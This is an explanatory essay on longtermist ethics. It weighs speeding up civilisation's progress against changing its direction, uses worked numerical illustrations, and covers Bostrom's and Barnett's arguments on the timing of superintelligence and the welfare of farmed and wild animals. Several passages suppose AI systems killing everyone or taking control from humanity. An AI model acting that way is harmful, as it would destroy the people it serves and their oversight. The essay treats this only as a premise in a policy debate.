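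A change of direction may also be temporary. If a reform raises the chance of good conditions by 0.1 percentage points for only a century, it is worth 20 units, however long civilisation lasts.

Changing direction can be worth more than speeding up even when we are very unsure which direction is better. If an adviser recommends the better direction 51 times in 100 and the worse one 49 times, the mistakes cancel most of the benefit, but 2 per cent of it remains. That is 4,000 units, about 40 times the value of the advancement. The benefit disappears only if the adviser does no better than chance.

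### Whether anyone can steer

One of Christiano's critics thought we might be in roughly that position. People have often sped up progress, the critic argued, but they have no reliable way to change where it leads, or to know that a change would be an improvement.

Christiano replied that research on institutions and decision-making had succeeded in the past and could do more. He also objected to speeding up progress as a defence against natural disasters. He argued that making such disasters 1 per cent less likely to end civilisation over the next year would do about as much good as 1 per cent faster progress over that year. The extra preparation would probably be much cheaper, because the world already spends vastly more on progress than on preparing for these disasters.

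Steering has clearly succeeded in some cases. Beckstead mentions that astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, that countries have reduced their stocks of nuclear weapons, and that health agencies watch for new diseases. Each of these defends against a known danger, so it is fairly easy to say what counts as success.

Changing values is harder to plan. Beckstead says that nobody could have predicted the lasting influence of Jesus's life. He suggests that the best approach may be an indirect one, such as improving education, science or political systems, but says nobody knows whether such broad efforts work better than narrow ones.

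Ord points out that people may have more influence if society is about to settle into one of several lasting states, because early actions could affect which one it reaches. The essay *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests postponing or bringing forward some irreversible decisions so that people make them differently. For example, a country could put off a permanent decision about the legal rights of digital minds until it knew more about whether they could suffer.

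The critic is probably right that pace responds more reliably to effort than direction does, but pace would have to be far easier to change for this to make it the better target. Ord expects most real projects to advance civilisation by days at best. In the illustration, advancing it by one day would gain about 0.27 units, as much as improving the odds of a good future by 1 in 740 million.

### The interests of people alive now

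These comparisons give most of the weight to people who don't exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also considered someone who cares only about existing people. For that person, extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would lose about 40 years of life. That harm is broadly comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would not automatically come before everything else. If new technology might let people live for centuries, this person would also have a strong reason to speed it up, because anyone who died before it arrived would not benefit.

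Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to AI that far surpasses human abilities. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. It then raises life expectancy if

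(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever the risk is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom argues that even once the risk of launching superintelligence falls below 97 per cent, it may be better to wait, because waiting may make it safer. But about 170,000 people die every day, so many would die during a delay. For most of the risks and rates of safety progress he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. In many cases he favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it widely, since researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to study.

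One critic pointed out that the simple rule would also justify killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42. Most people would find this monstrous, so they must care about more than the average.

Bostrom allows for some of this caution. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and that accounting for such preferences makes the best delay somewhat longer. He also points out that people's interests differ, since an old or sick person may not live to see a late launch, while a healthy child has more time to wait.

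Self-interest doesn't always favour speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it left out important considerations, including how timing affects existential risk from an impersonal point of view.

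#### Barnett's case for faster AI

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) defends putting present people first. He argues that since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, nobody can claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. He considers faster medical progress and economic growth much easier to foresee.

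Barnett also denies that extinction caused by AI would be astronomical waste in Bostrom's sense. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and could settle the galaxy themselves. He still thinks extinction would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today. But he thinks we should weigh their deaths against the lives that AI could save, without also counting trillions of future lives as lost.

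This argument depends on what the AI systems would do next. A civilisation of conscious, happy machines might be as valuable as a human one. If the machines felt nothing, or created great suffering, the replacement would be a permanent change of direction, and the far future would matter again. Barnett thinks machines could have moral value just as people do. He adds that anyone who wants a delay must show it would permanently improve the far future, not just postpone an inevitable transfer of control to AI.

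Barnett would accept a one-year delay in advanced AI that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one. Counting lives supports both judgements. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of killing eight billion people by at least 0.8 percentage points, and a ten-year delay would need to cut it by about eight.

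In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would last ten years. The benefit needed to justify it depends on whom we count:

| Who counts | Cost of a ten-year delay | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 620 million deaths | about 8 percentage points less risk of extinction |
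| Everyone over the next million years | 990 units, if the outcome is good | about 0.0005 percentage points better odds of a good outcome |

The first figure is probably too high, because new treatments take time to test and reach patients. But the gap between the two figures is so large that more precise numbers would not close it. People who agree about the dangers of AI could still disagree about a ten-year delay if they differ on how much future people matter.

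Barnett's support for acceleration depends on factual claims as well as values. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to reduce the danger. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer, he says, mainly because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. This method would not work for a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

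### If progress could stop

Some people want faster progress because they fear it could otherwise end. Beckstead gives the example of a resource that civilisation needs only until it reaches a higher level of technology. Suppose a society has enough fuel for 150 years but will need 155 years to invent a replacement. Advancing progress by ten years would save it, provided the fuel still lasted 150 years. But if a more advanced society burned fuel faster, the fuel might still run out before the replacement arrived.

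The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, thinks progress is fairly robust. The technological progress of the last few thousand years happened without a plan, because people wanted things like cheaper energy and faster transport, and they still do. Vinding considers it plausible that technology will keep improving until it reaches physical limits. At current rates, he says, computers could reach those limits within about 250 years.

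If so, an invention today mostly brings forward a level of technology that civilisation would reach anyway. Different civilisations might end up with nearly identical machines but use them for very different purposes. Vinding therefore suggests working on values and institutions rather than pushing for better technology, though he presents this as speculation.

Vinding notes that computing power has risen steadily for decades, while it is much less clear that values and institutions have moved in any particular direction. He takes this as a sign that values and institutions are more open to influence. But it could also mean that influence fades, and that a reform people win today will be gone in a century. His advice is most persuasive if some values will eventually become locked in, because people could then try to improve the values in force when that happens.

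If progress could stop for good, preventing that would matter far more than bringing progress forward. In the illustration, a permanent halt would leave the world at 1 unit a year for a million years. Preventing it would gain about 99 million units if the outcome was good, or lose about 101 million if it was bad. These effects are a million times those of a one-year advancement, because preventing a halt changes which future happens, while an advancement only brings the same future a year sooner. Someone who defends progress because it is fragile is therefore worried about direction, and a pessimist who agrees that it is fragile has to consider whether a halt would be so bad.

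### How sure a pessimist has to be

So far, the value of an advancement has depended on an outcome that nobody knows. If the chance of the bad outcome is q, a one-year advancement is worth on average

99 × (1 − q) − 101 × q = 99 − 200q

The advancement has positive expected value if the bad outcome is less than 49.5 per cent likely. The threshold is just under half because today's world is slightly good and the advancement shortens it by a year. If the chance of the bad outcome is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 21 units.

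The threshold can be very different if one outcome is more extreme than the other:

| Yearly value if things go well | Yearly value if they go badly | An advancement is good on average if the chance of the bad outcome is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | below 49.5% |
| 1,000 | −100 | below 90.8% |
| 100 | −400 | below 19.8% |
| 100 | −1,000 | below 9.0% |
| 100 | 2 | anything at all |

The values −400 and −1,000 are what the original bad outcome would be worth if suffering counted four or ten times as much as happiness, the two ends of MacAskill's range. Two people could both think the bad outcome 15 per cent likely, yet one could welcome faster progress and the other oppose it. In the last case, even the worse future is better than the present, so getting there sooner is always an improvement. Someone who merely expects the future to fall short of its potential may be in that position.

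All of this assumes that advancing progress doesn't change when civilisation ends. If it does, the value of an advancement depends only on whether the world is good now, and not on the chance of a bad outcome.

Steering does not require the same confidence, because cutting the chance of the bad outcome by 0.1 percentage points is worth 200,000 units whether that chance starts at 10 or 90 per cent. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore work together on better institutions, as long as they agreed which ones were better.

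They might disagree about preventing extinction. If the bad outcome is 40 per cent likely, the future is worth 20 million units on average, so reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points gains 20,000 units. If the bad outcome is 60 per cent likely, the same reduction loses 20,000 units. In this illustration, Bostrom's advice to put survival first requires the good outcome to be at least as likely as the bad one, but Beckstead's broader advice to improve civilisation's direction does not.

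### What the negative judgement rests on

Most of the long-term trends in human welfare are encouraging. Global life expectancy at birth has risen from just over 30 years in 1900 to roughly 73 now, a figure Bostrom takes from the United Nations. The share of children who die before their fifth birthday has fallen from more than 40 per cent two centuries ago to less than 4 per cent today. Someone who considers only human welfare therefore needs a reason to expect a reversal, such as war, ecological damage or uncontrolled AI, before calling the direction bad.

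Trends for animals look very different. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens. That is about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has grown less than threefold. Fish farms kill many billions more animals, though nobody has an accurate count.

Counting these animals can reverse the verdict on the present, the past trend or both. Suppose that human life as a whole was worth 2 billion units a year in the early 1960s and is worth 8 billion now. Suppose also that the number of farmed land animals alive at any time has risen from 7 billion to 30 billion, and that each has a bad life. The result depends on how bad we think those lives are:

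| Value of one animal's year | World in the early 1960s (billions) | World now (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| −0.1 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −7.0 |

The world was already good and has become much better if a chicken's bad year matters a tenth as much as a person's good one, but it was bad and has become much worse if the chicken's year matters half as much. People could therefore agree on all the figures for farming and human health and still disagree about which direction civilisation has been heading. A sheep on a hillside probably has a better life than a chicken in a crowded shed, so treating all farmed animals alike would be misleading, but a more careful calculation would still need to include how much each kind of animal's life matters compared with a person's.

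Wildlife figures are harder to interpret. The Living Planet Index, which covers thousands of populations of wild vertebrates, fell by 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020. The index averages the proportional changes in different populations, so a small population can affect it as much as a large one, and the fall does not mean that 73 per cent of wild animals have disappeared. If one population falls from 10 animals to 1 while another stays at 990, an index of this kind falls by 68 per cent, although the total number of animals falls by less than 1 per cent.

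Even a large fall in the number of wild animals could be good or bad. An ecological critic sees the decline of wild species as a loss in itself. Someone who shares Tomasik's worry that many wild animals lead painful lives may think fewer animals means less suffering. Both might call civilisation's direction bad, but for opposite reasons, and they would disagree about whether restoring forests would improve it.

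These figures are also better evidence about the present than about a future that might last a million years. To predict that future, we need to know whether people will keep treating animals as they do now, and whether they will treat digital minds the same way. Beckstead thinks preventing suffering on factory farms has very little effect on the far future, so he gives it a lower priority than he otherwise would. Someone who expects today's attitudes towards animals to shape later attitudes towards digital minds would give it a higher priority.

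Technology might also end factory farming without changing people's attitudes to animals. If meat grown from cells became cheaper than chicken, most people might switch to save money. But a society that gave up factory farms only because of price might go back to them if prices changed, and it would have no particular reason to care whether digital minds suffered if they were cheap to use.
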